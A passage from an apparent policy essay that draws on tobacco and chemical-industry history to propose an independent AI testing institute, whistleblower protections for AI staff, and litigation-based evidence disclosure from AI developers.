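The tobacco companies' council and the Health Effects Institute both paid independent scientists with industry money. The institute has been more credible because half of its core funding came from the government, sponsors could not choose the studies, and it published every result. DuPont's settlement over PFOA achieved similar credibility by letting both sides choose the scientists before anyone knew what they would find.

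An AI institute would also need a legal right to test models and enough computing power to run them. Funding is a smaller obstacle. A 0.1% levy on one developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, more than the $7.5 million that the Health Effects Institute's air-pollution programme received from government and industry combined in its 2025 financial year.

Public funding alone does not make an institution independent of companies. Onwurah's letter also concerned Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Anthropic had appointed Clifford to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep his public post. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. An AI institute would need rules about its leaders' other jobs as well as its sources of funding.

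Such an institute might still be too slow, as the Health Effects Institute was in its early years. An AI institute could focus mainly on questions that outlast a particular model, such as whether safety training survives further training, and leave urgent tests of new models to bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Protection for staff

Powerful allies helped the tobacco whistleblowers more than any statute did, and TSCA's whistleblower clause was too narrow to be much use. An AI whistleblower law has to protect people who report dangers that break no existing rule, cover contractors and outside evaluators, and compensate whistleblowers for shares they lose.

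Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an employee who learns that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy. When they wrote in 2025, the release might not have been illegal. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so the state's general whistleblower law should protect an employee who reports such a breach.

Employers' best objection is that employees could use broad whistleblower protection as a cover for taking trade secrets, though a government office that takes reports in confidence would address most of this concern. No law can help staff who don't know what other scientists at their company have found, as Kris Hansen didn't at 3M.

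### Evidence from lawsuits

Courts got more evidence from the tobacco and chemical companies than regulators did. Lawsuits made millions of tobacco documents public and brought DuPont's blood data to the EPA. They also cost the companies far more than fines did. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that the 1998 tobacco settlement required payments of $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years.

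Lawsuits are slow and usually begin with an injury, so before a catastrophe happens there may be no victim to sue on behalf of. Bommasani and colleagues recall the 1988 Morris worm, a program that spread beyond the control of its author, Robert Morris, and compromised 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet in a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses the worm had exposed remained.

California's case against OpenAI suggests one way around this. The attorney general can sue over deceptive safety claims and public nuisance without waiting for a catastrophe. If the case continues, the state could demand internal test results, and a settlement could require OpenAI to publish them, as the Minnesota settlement required of the tobacco companies. For this to work, developers have to keep the relevant logs and model versions, because a company that routinely deletes old logs could destroy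 the evidence before anyone asked for it.

The threat of disclosure in court can also make companies investigate risks less, which may be why Reynolds closed its laboratory. AI developers have the same incentive. A law that required certain tests, and required companies to keep the records, would limit how far they could act on that incentive.
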